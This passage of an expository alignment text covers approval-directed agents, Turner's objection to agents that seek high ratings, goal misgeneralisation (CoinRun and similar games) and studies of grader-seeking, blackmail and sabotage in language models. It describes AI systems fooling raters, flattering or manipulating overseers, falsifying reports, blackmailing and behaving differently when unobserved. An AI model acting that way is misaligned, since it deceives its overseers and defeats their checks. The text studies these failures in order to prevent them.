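Demski named two difficulties with this design, which Byrnes explains further in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. One is that no real person can do the rating. Some robot planners score up to 9,000 plans for a single decision, which would take an overseer 150 hours at one minute per plan. Byrnes expects useful work from advanced AI to require billions or trillions of ratings of plans written in an internal code that people can't read.

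Designers therefore have to train a model that imitates the overseer, and the model can be wrong. Christiano is uneasy about training it from examples alone and would not use such an agent when the stakes are high. A clever enough agent would learn that "approval" means whatever rating somebody later enters in the records. If an intruder could enter ratings, the agent might start following the intruder's ratings as soon as it expected them, before the intruder entered any.

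The other difficulty is that even a perfect imitation of the overseer has only the overseer's knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. An overseer would not know whether to approve. The finance director would have the same trouble with a plan to lower a storage system's "replication factor", the number of copies it keeps.

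Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer in stages, with each agent helping people oversee the next. Byrnes doubts that this can produce very powerful AI. One reader thought Byrnes was too sceptical, because the language model GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved an open problem in mathematics. The same reader suggested rewarding the agent for explanations that the imagined overseer can follow, arguing that any genuine new concept must be built from simpler ones. Such explanations would help the director with the replication factor. But an agent that chooses explanations by their ratings may prefer a persuasive one to a correct one.

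### Turner's objection

In 2022, Turner argued that approval-directed agents share a fault with every design in which the agent aims at a high rating. Garrett Baker co-wrote the first of the essays. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that aims at high ratings does not aim at the thing that the ratings measure.
2. For any rater that people can build, some possible plans would fool it.
3. A capable agent that aims at high ratings will look for those plans and find them.
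4. A better rater does not solve the problem, because a capable agent can find its errors too.

Turner illustrates the difference between a rating and what it measures by imagining two people obsessed with diamonds, one with pink diamonds and the other with white. If they became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds. An AI that wanted high *estimates* of the number of diamonds would not, because it could get high estimates more easily in other ways.

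The claim that some plan will fool the rater depends on the number of possible plans. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, and the rater must not greatly overrate any of them. Turner thinks this is unachievable even when the goal is to plant flowers or move a strawberry. He takes that as a sign that the problem is the design rather than the difficulty of describing human values.

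The agent can exploit the rater without tampering with it. Even if the rating is hypothetical, such as the score that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, a capable agent could work out how Einstein judges plans and write one that exploits his weaknesses. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a rater that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the rater is reasonably smarter than the agent.

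Demski's argument doesn't protect against plans that mislead the imitation of the director. The present director would reject Plan E as the table describes it, but the planner could describe the same actions as "retire redundant copies once finance has agreed", and the imitation might give that an 8. Using the present overseer stops the agent from gaining by manipulating the director later, but not from gaining by misleading the imitation while it rates the plan.

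Turner concedes that approval-directed agents rate single actions, and that there are far fewer possible actions than plans. He expects little trouble of this kind if the agent can choose only among a handful of simple actions, but if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find some that fool the rater badly. MONA has the same limitation.

### The two children

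Turner explains the alternative with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would *judge* to be hard work and good behaviour.

At first, both versions of the boy study and behave. Then the boy who cares about her judgement learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher. His mental model of her now rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym, so he spends less time on his work. When he becomes far more intelligent, he searches the model for larger errors. He might discover that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head to 63 degrees, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

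The boy who cares about hard work never looks for such a trick. In Turner's account of the boy's first day at school, his friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that the conversation will distract him in mathematics. Because he wants to work hard in that class, he walks away on the pretext of asking about homework. He has compared two plans and chosen the better one, but his purpose was to work hard, not to find a plan he would rate highly.

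Turner therefore distinguishes between using ratings and aiming at them. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using ratings. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as the most fun is aiming at them. If a stranger offered each of them the highest-rated of all possible plans, the first might be curious but would have no strong wish to carry it out, since a plan with such an extreme rating may well exploit a quirk in his judgement. The second would want that plan more than anything else.

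### Instilled values can be wrong too

In the comments on these essays, Rohin Shah objected that the mother could also fail to instil the right value. Her son might end up valuing difficulty, enrol in ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who wants an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing a picture of one, and so teach it to value pictures. To prevent this, the trainer needs a rater that can tell pictures from diamonds, and an agent that aims at ratings would need the same.

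Turner replied that values, unlike raters, don't have to be nearly perfect. In his account, a fondness for sweets consists of thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for a sweet when one is in view. Someone who lost a few of them would still like sweets. But if an agent is searching for a rater's mistakes, a single large mistake can determine everything the agent does. An agent that values diamonds also has a reason to avoid any line of thought that would fool it, because being fooled would lead it to make fewer diamonds.

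This reply works better for values that are incomplete than for values that point at the wrong thing. Shah noted that an AI that valued pictures of diamonds would use all its intelligence to make pictures. He also thought that an AI with the right value could run into the same problem as one that aims at ratings. If it found a cheaper way to make diamonds that left impurities in them, it would have to decide how impure a diamond can be. With a huge number of factories, even a saving of 0.001% would be worth a lot, so its search for savings would lead it toward borderline cases of what it counts as a diamond.

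Charles Foster, another commenter, defended Turner by distinguishing how an agent makes decisions from how trainers get it to decide that way. Foster argued that training can go wrong under any design, and that having the agent aim for high ratings adds a second problem. Shah thought the second problem would be small once trainers had solved the first, because they would need much the same tools for both.

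One difference does favour Turner. A rater used only in training has to judge only what the agent does in training, whereas a rater whose approval the agent seeks has to judge every plan the agent will ever produce, including plans it thinks of after becoming much smarter. Shah answered that becoming smarter is also risky for an agent with instilled values, since it could damage those values. He added that a good rater would reject any plan that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the rater to match.

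### Whether planners can avoid the problem

Christiano replied that designers can't simply decline to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. Unless planning turns out to be ineffective, or everyone agrees not to use it, somebody has to find a way to make it safe. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that an AI that searches less thoroughly would lose to a rival with the same resources that searches as hard as it can.

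Turner answered that he was not against planning. He thinks an agent that aims at ratings is the less efficient design, because it puts effort into finding plans that fool its rater and then needs more effort to make the rater resist them. He compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside. But he said he had no method for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

Wei Dai pointed out that charitable funders already face applicants who want a high rating, and that they respond by improving their assessments rather than giving up. Turner agreed that funders should do this in the world as it is, but said that someone designing a charity from scratch would be foolish to fill it with staff who cared only about impressing the funders.

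Turner also argued that realistic agents face much less of this danger because they consider few plans. He says he usually thinks of three at most. Shah objected that this leaves open where those three come from, since they are certainly not random. In TD-MPC2, for example, even a short list from the policy prior reflects a long search for high ratings during training. Wei Dai noted that people also consider few plans, yet still invent and join cults. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might find as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted this point and raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, but held that an agent that isn't looking for them will find far fewer.

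The commenters also had trouble telling the two kinds of agent apart. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes at a time, accepts the first one predicted to yield more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Shah said he would have expected Turner to classify this as an agent that aims at ratings. Turner later admitted he was somewhat confused about how to define the distinction, and said this was why he relied on examples.

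Byrnes offered a way to make Turner's objection clearer. Everyone does whatever they feel most motivated to do, so in one sense every person follows the highest rating. Hedonists also think about the rating itself and plan how to raise it. The same distinction applies to an AI whose world model includes its own rater. Its goals can be about the diamonds in that model or about the rater's output in that model, and it has a reason to fool the rater only in the second case. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this. On this reading, his objection is about what an agent's goals refer to, and it does not necessarily apply to a planner just because the planner picks its top-rated plan.

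### Which premises hold up

The replies don't refute the first premise, since a high rating for diamonds isn't a diamond. There is also good evidence for the second premise, that any given rater can be fooled by some plans. For example, superhuman Go programs have a lasting blind spot.

The third premise is true of some agents that Turner did not have in mind. The planners that failed in the Wall task had no goals about their raters and could not study them. They kept whatever plans scored best, and this was enough to replace working plans with adversarial ones. An agent with good values might therefore make the same errors if it searches the same way. Turner expects such an agent to avoid thoughts that it thinks will mislead it. But it can do this only when it can foresee the mistake, and in the Wall task the planner's own predictions gave little warning.

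The fourth premise, that better raters won't help, is the least settled. Shah points out that a rater doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent it rates can't exploit it. The rater could also examine all the reasoning behind a plan and the agent's whole training history. The Go results favour Turner, because attackers kept beating defenders that used far more computing power. But the defenders saw only the stones on the board, not the attacker's reasoning, so those results don't test the kind of rater Shah describes.

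Christiano had anticipated part of this objection, noting that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might discover actions that Hugh overrates. His remedy is to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. Hugh would not approve of the step "look for actions that Hugh misjudges", so Arthur would never take it. If this worked, it would meet Turner's objection, because no part of Arthur would be aiming for a high rating. But Hugh would have to judge huge numbers of small mental steps, and at some level Arthur has to follow ordinary program instructions without consulting Hugh's opinion. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way without giving it goals of its own.

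### Pride as an imagined judge

Byrnes thinks the human mind already contains something like an approval-directed agent. In March 2026, he described a man named Alex who is proud of his honesty. Byrnes suggests that this pride comes from at least one person whom Alex greatly admires and who values honesty. He calls this person Hugh, after Christiano's overseer.

Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad, which counts against it, though Alex might still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons to.

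Byrnes attributes this to *Approval Reward*, a drive he believes is innate in nearly everyone. He explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that it acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Each feels good when the other seems pleased and bad when the other seems displeased. The brain extends this response to absent people, so just imagining a friend's reaction brings a little pleasure or discomfort. Byrnes thinks this may happen thousands of times a day.

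Byrnes argues that this also explains how people carry out long plans. When someone saves for three months to buy a car, he says, the reward starts at once, because the saver is proud of the plan and tells friends about it, or imagines doing so. Each step therefore has a positive valence of its own, even though the saver seems to be accepting discomfort now for a reward later.

If a programmer secretly pressed an ordinary reward button whenever a robot was seen to follow the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want people to *notice* it following the rules, and to break them when nobody was looking. Approval Reward can do better because it responds to a person's own thoughts, so a secret plan to deceive someone feels bad even if nobody would ever discover it.

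The imagined judge doesn't have to be an expert, or even exist. Byrnes points out that a physicist's conduct may depend on what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of it, though neither could assess a paper on string theory. This partly avoids the problem of plans that the overseer wouldn't understand. The finance director may know nothing about replication factors, but an imagined director could still object to an agent that hides the risk. The imagined director wouldn't help if the agent didn't know the change was risky.

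Byrnes presents pride as evidence that a general intelligence can work this way, not as a plan for building one. He said in March that he did not know whether it would lead to a solution to either of Demski's difficulties.

### Doubts about building it into an AI

AI systems that learn by reinforcement would not have Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The reward functions that researchers use almost always respond to an agent's behaviour, not to its thoughts. Language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, which they pick up by imitation. Some researchers find this encouraging, and others think it will break down as models improve. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become the most advanced kind of AI.

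*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers how programmers might add the drive to a brain-like AI. They would have to find and label the AI's internal representations of human emotions, perhaps after it had watched many hours of video. They would then have people talk to the AI and praise its work. Programmers would have one advantage over parents raising a child, because they could choose whom the AI admires. A reader of the March essay had worried about this choice and asked what would happen if many copies of an AI came to seek one another's approval instead of people's.

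Even if the AI admires the right person, it could fail to learn what that person values. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and therefore comes to admire others who know about it. Programmers could try the first route by choosing someone who admires honesty for the AI to admire. But the occasions on which this person approves of the AI will not all involve honesty. Because they all involve the person expressing approval, the AI would tend to learn how to seem honest, which Byrnes also expects to be easier to learn than honesty. It would then be willing to lie for approval.

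Byrnes prefers the second route. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in being one. He believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He would like such an AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people, even when they don't want to hear them. He hates this plan and expects it to fail, but calls it his favourite because the others he can think of seem worse.

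It is still risky for an AI to want approval from real people. Byrnes argues that an AI will flatter people if it wants their immediate approval and brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. Demski's argument addresses only the brainwashing, so flattery is still a risk. For example, a director who enjoys good news may give a high rating today to an agent that reports every backup as safe.

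Pride might also depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A far more intelligent AI might lose this restraint, because it could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. As counterevidence, Byrnes notes that he worries about getting caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie, yet is hardly bothered by annoying someone when he disagrees with them in public. This suggests that he cares more about being honest than about what others think of him. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme difference in power, but only in an AI that acquired them in the right way.

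They would also have to compete with the AI's other desires. Byrnes expects an AI would need sympathy as well as pride, because sympathy alone might lead it to maximise pleasure by any means, such as strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Pride in respecting people's wishes should prevent this. But the AI might instead gradually shift social norms, without breaking any, until people accepted such treatment. Byrnes thinks a foresighted AI could notice that it was doing this and object, provided neither desire was too strong, but he does not know how to balance them.

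### When imagined approval drifts

A reader of the March essay raised the more basic problem that no feedback would correct the imagined judge's approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. The real Hugh can tell Alex that he has misunderstood, whereas a cartoon character can't. Byrnes answered that he was interested in how brains produce such motives and was not proposing to copy them directly. He pointed out that some people stick to their principles even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. This shows how stable such motives can be, but a person with mistaken principles could be just as steadfast.

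Byrnes returned to the problem later in 2026 in an imagined debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist argues that pride needs real experiences of approval and disapproval to keep it on course, since people often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need such experiences, programmers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need them.

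Feedback from real people brings back the errors that the imagined judge was meant to avoid. If the AI keeps learning from their reactions, it will eventually reach situations where those reactions no longer match what its designers intended. If it stops, the meaning of what it has already learned may shift as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but tentatively leans towards continued learning, because that is how human society already works. The firm's agent would then keep getting feedback from the real finance director, which would also teach it which reports the director likes to hear.

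## How a rating learns the wrong thing

A rater can learn something other than what its designers intended, without anyone noticing until conditions change. It can then misjudge even ordinary plans. Researchers call this *misgeneralisation*. A planner has to search to find adversarial plans, but searching less doesn't help with misgeneralisation, because the rater may misjudge even the first plan the agent considers.

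### Harm and getting caught

Suppose the firm trains its harm rater on last year's deletions. The designers want to label a deletion harmful if it destroyed data somebody needed, but they only find out about these losses when someone complains.

| Deletion | Needed data lost | Complaint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales database | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| Temporary files | No | No | Harmless |
| A colleague's draft report | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
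| Unopened backups | Yes | Not yet | Harmless |

"Deletions that destroy needed data" and "deletions that lead to complaints" both fit the first three rows. Only the second concept fits the fourth, because the designers didn't know about the loss when they labelled it. A rater that matches the labels perfectly will therefore learn to predict complaints. It will give a low harm score to a plan that deletes the backups and then sends staff a reassuring message. A better world model makes this problem worse, because it predicts more accurately which losses nobody will notice.

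Byrnes sees the same ambiguity in training an AI to be honest. If people label what the AI does, their labels can't separate "the AI said something dishonest" from "people caught the AI saying something dishonest". He thinks an AI that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, but he considers the approach risky.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents on simple video games, always with the correct reward, and then changed something that had been constant during training. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always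 at the right end, next to a wall.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
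| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are twice as many keys as chests. Sometimes the agent even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

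To distinguish this failure from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the new conditions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first probability is that of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals. The second is that of the path if the agent is following some fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher than the second. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be came out as 99.99% likely to be goal-directed, compared with 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly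 becomes impossible in large environments.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward more often. Complaints have both advantages over lost data, because they are easy to recognise and may arrive within the hour, whereas a missing backup may cause no trouble for months.

### What the critic learned

The agents in these games have a critic as well as a policy, which chooses their actions. Planners often use a critic to rate plans, so the most relevant experiment here tested the critic separately. Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A planner that used this critic to score where its plans end would give higher scores to plans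 that end at the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there or come back. But the agent kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to rate being at the wall highly, but neither had learned that the goal was to get the coin.

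An agent's behaviour may therefore not show what its critic has learned. If designers added a search that relied on the critic, the agent might pursue a goal it had never shown before. Nobody tested this, because these agents acted without searching. Their critic forecast reward rather than harm, but a cost critic like SPOWL's also learns from what happened after each state, so it could just as easily learn to predict cost from something that merely accompanied the harm.

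### Adding cases that tell the concepts apart

Even a small share of varied training levels can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000), the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze, spreading the cheese over a larger area around the corner also helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

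New cases help only if the two concepts call for different behaviour in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases *distinguishing*. In its version of keys and chests, a level with 3 keys and 10 chests is barely distinguishing, because an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it doesn't need.

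A thousand more deletions followed by prompt complaints would not teach the firm's rater to tell harm from complaints. The rater needs examples of losses that nobody noticed, labelled "harmful". The firm could create some in a copy of its systems by deleting a backup, telling nobody, and labelling the deletion according to whether the data can still be restored. But designers can create such examples only if they have already thought of what the rater might learn in place of harm, such as complaints.

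### When the substitute is the grader

Training on varied cases may not stop a rating from tracking whatever the grader rewards instead of the intended concept. New cases can't count against this substitute, because the grader judges them too, as in Demski's bridge-building example. Where the grader is mistaken, its verdicts count against the intended concept. In CoinRun, moving the coin helped because the reward moved with it. Højmark and colleagues argue similarly that broader training is not enough, since a model that skilfully pleases its grader may score as well as one that does what its developers intend.

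Their experiments on OpenAI's o3 tried to tell these two kinds of model apart. They taught the model what the grader wants by training it on thousands of invented documents, because it might disbelieve a prompt or treat it as a test. At first, the documents described only one party's preferences, and this failed. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse European law and adopted the style.

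The researchers tested which of two parties a model sides with when their preferences conflict. They taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing code and that users prefer the other. They taught a second copy the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, each will tend to write code the way it learned the grader prefers. Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during its training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

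The promise-breaking test gave a similar result. Based on the published percentages, the late version's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task as when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earlier version, they were about twice as high. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

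The shorter account also covers two models that Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tasks. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's tendency to follow the grader on coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

A language model that rates plans could have the same fault. If its developers trained it to agree with human labels, it may have learned to predict what the labellers would say. Good scores on new labelled examples wouldn't rule this out, and its ratings could change if it inferred that nobody was checking them.

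### Finding almost the right concept

Designers who edit the value of a concept inside the agent don't depend on labels in this way, but they may edit the wrong concept. If they locate "human flourishing" by finding the neurons that respond to those words in a video, as Byrnes suggested, they may find the concept of a person saying "human flourishing", or even of a person saying it in a video. An agent that valued either of these would favour plans in which people said the phrase, whether or not they flourished. Byrnes adds that the agent must understand that the world is real and the videos are not. This might require training it in a robot body, which could put its developers at a disadvantage against competitors.

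Such a mistake can be hard to correct. One reader of the proposal imagined someone who thinks that the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling. If you tell this person that the real moon is a huge, distant rock, they will judge your advice by their present values. By those values the paper circle is a good moon, and it is much easier to protect. Judging plans by present ratings stops an agent from switching off its harm penalty, but it can also keep the agent from correcting a mistaken rating.

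Designers therefore need to check the concept before they raise its value. Besides studying the neurons, Byrnes suggests training as many as 30,000 extra scores, one for each word in a dictionary, to show what each of the agent's thoughts is about. These scores would not affect the agent's choices. If a plan for human flourishing scored high on "speech" and "video" but low on "health", the designers would have reason to examine the concept further. But the scores are also learned, so they can be wrong too.

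The CoinRun study shows that changing the input can reveal more than inspecting the network. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's forecast. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but enemies and saws sometimes did too, and the maps could not rule out that the coin mattered. Comparing images with and without a coin showed much more clearly whether it did.

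Researchers can already detect some signs of grader-seeking in language models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But looking for one suspected substitute is easier than confirming that a concept is the right one.

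Byrnes doubts that anyone will be able to prove what a concept in an agent's world model means. One approach would be to match the agent's model to one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. He expects the match to be fuzzy, with each model containing concepts the other lacks. He has faint hope because machine translation programs can learn to match two languages without translated examples.

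### The first-person problem

An AI can learn the right concept and still learn the wrong aversion. Suppose designers show an AI a video in which Alice deceives Bob, and label the scene as bad. They want the AI to dislike deceiving people, but it may instead learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes calls this the *first-person problem*. He would congratulate someone who told him their AI disliked being deceptive, but if they said it disliked people being deceptive, he would want them to switch it off before it escaped human control.

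Suppose an agent can prevent ten lies by the firm's staff by telling one lie itself, and it rates each lie at −1. If it counts everyone's lies, lying scores −1 and staying honest scores −10, so it lies. If it counts only its own lies, lying scores −1 and staying honest scores 0, so it stays honest. A more powerful agent that counts everyone's lies might control what people can say to each other.

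Byrnes prefers an agent that counts only its own actions, because it would be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. He acknowledges that people who think this way often care too much about avoiding blame and too little about harm they fail to prevent. The firm's agent might leave a failing backup disk alone because the loss would not be its fault.

Designers could avoid the problem by labelling the agent's own actions instead of videos. But then the agent has to act before it has learned what to avoid, and the labels again can't separate acting dishonestly from getting caught. Byrnes thinks human social instincts might offer a better method, since people who see all their friends wearing green lipstick often come to want to wear it too. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI similar instincts.

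### Training that carried over

Training about other people's choices can change a language model's own choices. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training and measured the amount of training text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

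| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good choices in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the training changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. This training also reduced misbehaviour the most in a broader assessment. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test results without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such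 training.

A harm rater's good score on cases resembling its training data is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes harm in general. The firm should also test the rater on harms that look nothing like the deletions it learned from, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

The advice experiment is encouraging for the first-person problem, but the model produces the advice itself, which is different from watching Alice deceive Bob. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is a closer match. They trained models on stories about AI characters that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

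Some of the problem remained. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 did harm more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after the new training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The model seems to have partly learned how a character called Claude behaves but doesn't always apply this to itself.

The reasons in the training examples mattered more than the choices. To produce the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, little better than with no extra training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical training examples can adopt different values if they first learn from different documents about how they should behave. An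 explanation can therefore determine which of several concepts a model learns from the same examples, and a bad explanation could presumably lead it to learn the wrong one.

Designers could use this for a harm rater built from a language model, by teaching it that deleting backups is bad because the firm may need the data, not because someone will complain. A cost critic in a robot can't learn this way, since it receives only numbers.

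Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples with the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's ordinary training. The examples it chose worked even less well than those in the table's second row. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such situations. None of the other 2026 studies came closer to testing a learned harm rating, and none of the studies tested a separate rater inside a planner.

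Their results have other limits. Most come from small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't fully explain why the methods work. They also don't claim that teaching reasons would stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating, so such teaching may not prevent grader-seeking.

### Concepts that split

A concept can be right in every familiar case, then give conflicting answers when features that always occurred together are separated. The second maze is a simple example. During training, the reward was always both yellow and a line, so the agent never had to learn which feature mattered. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went by colour, which was consistent with its training.

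The same could happen to the firm's concept of a backup. In the old system, each backup was a separate file from which the firm could restore all the data. A new storage system might save space by keeping one copy of each block of data and letting hundreds of backups share it. Deleting one block could then ruin hundreds of backups without removing anything that looks like a backup file, while deleting an entire backup might lose no data because the other backups contain it too. A rater that had learned to protect separate files would wrongly rate the first deletion as harmless and the second as harmful.

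This case has a clear answer, because the firm wants to be able to restore its data. For "human flourishing", there may be no fact that settles the answer. Byrnes asks what the phrase would mean in a future with people who are part computer, or with superintelligent octopuses. An agent that kept looking for the closest match to its old concept might even replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*, if the game matched better than anything it could do with real people.

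### Detecting edge cases

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect when an agent's concepts stop working. Signs of this might include the agent's separate ratings of a plan becoming very uncertain or disagreeing in new ways. The overall rating might also swing between good and bad as the agent considers different aspects of the plan, or its world model might settle on a situation to which it assigns a very low probability.

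These signs should appear most clearly when a concept splits, but may not appear at all when a rater has learned a consistent substitute. A rater that predicts complaints need not be uncertain about a plan that reliably prevents them. Likewise, the CoinRun critic gave a high forecast at the end wall whether or not the coin was there.

Deciding what the agent should do once it detects such a case is harder. The simplest answer is to rate the plan as bad, so that the agent does nothing when in doubt. Byrnes considers this mostly harmless, except in emergencies where the agent has to act, such as when it is flying a burning aeroplane. But if the agent never did anything useful, its programmers would keep reducing its caution until it did, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough.

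The agent could instead stop and let people decide. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that plays the game of the same name. ACE first trains with the coin in its usual place, then explores levels where the coin has moved, without receiving any reward there. It forms two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and a person chooses between them by looking at an image for each. This works in a game because a person can easily see which image shows the coin. A more capable agent might have thoughts that no picture can show, and Byrnes doubts that tools for reading them will be reliable enough.

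A more capable agent could explain its own uncertainty, if it wanted to. Byrnes points out that people who are trying to help someone ask for clarification without needing a special program for it. But the agent would have to learn to want to help, and that motive could go wrong in the same ways as any other. The agent might not know what to do if its supervisor were drunk or confused. If it had learned to value the supervisor's "yes" instead of their informed judgement, it would have a reason to ask leading questions.

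## How ratings change as the agent learns and reflects

Even if designers find the right concept and give it the right value, the agent may not keep that value. Training keeps adjusting the agent's ratings to match its rewards. A more capable agent might also change its own ratings, or come to believe that they don't apply.

### How reward wears away an aversion

Suppose the firm's designers set the agent's value for deleting unopened backups to −10. Each deletion lowers the bill and earns a reward of 1, and the reward takes no account of the risk. After each deletion, the agent moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

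$$Q_{n+1}=Q_n+0.1\,(1-Q_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_n=1-11\times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 23 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of deleting | −10 | −8.9 | −5.5 | −2.8 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The value turns positive at the 23rd update. Starting with a much stronger aversion delays this by relatively few updates, because each update removes a tenth of the remaining gap. A starting value of −100 turns positive at the 44th update, and −1,000 at the 66th. If a disk failed and the reward reflected the loss, the value would fall again, but the backups would already be gone.

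This is an example of a general result about Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each situation. It moves that value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard theorem. If the numbers of situations and actions are finite, rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, the values converge to those of the best possible behaviour, provided that the step sizes α satisfy

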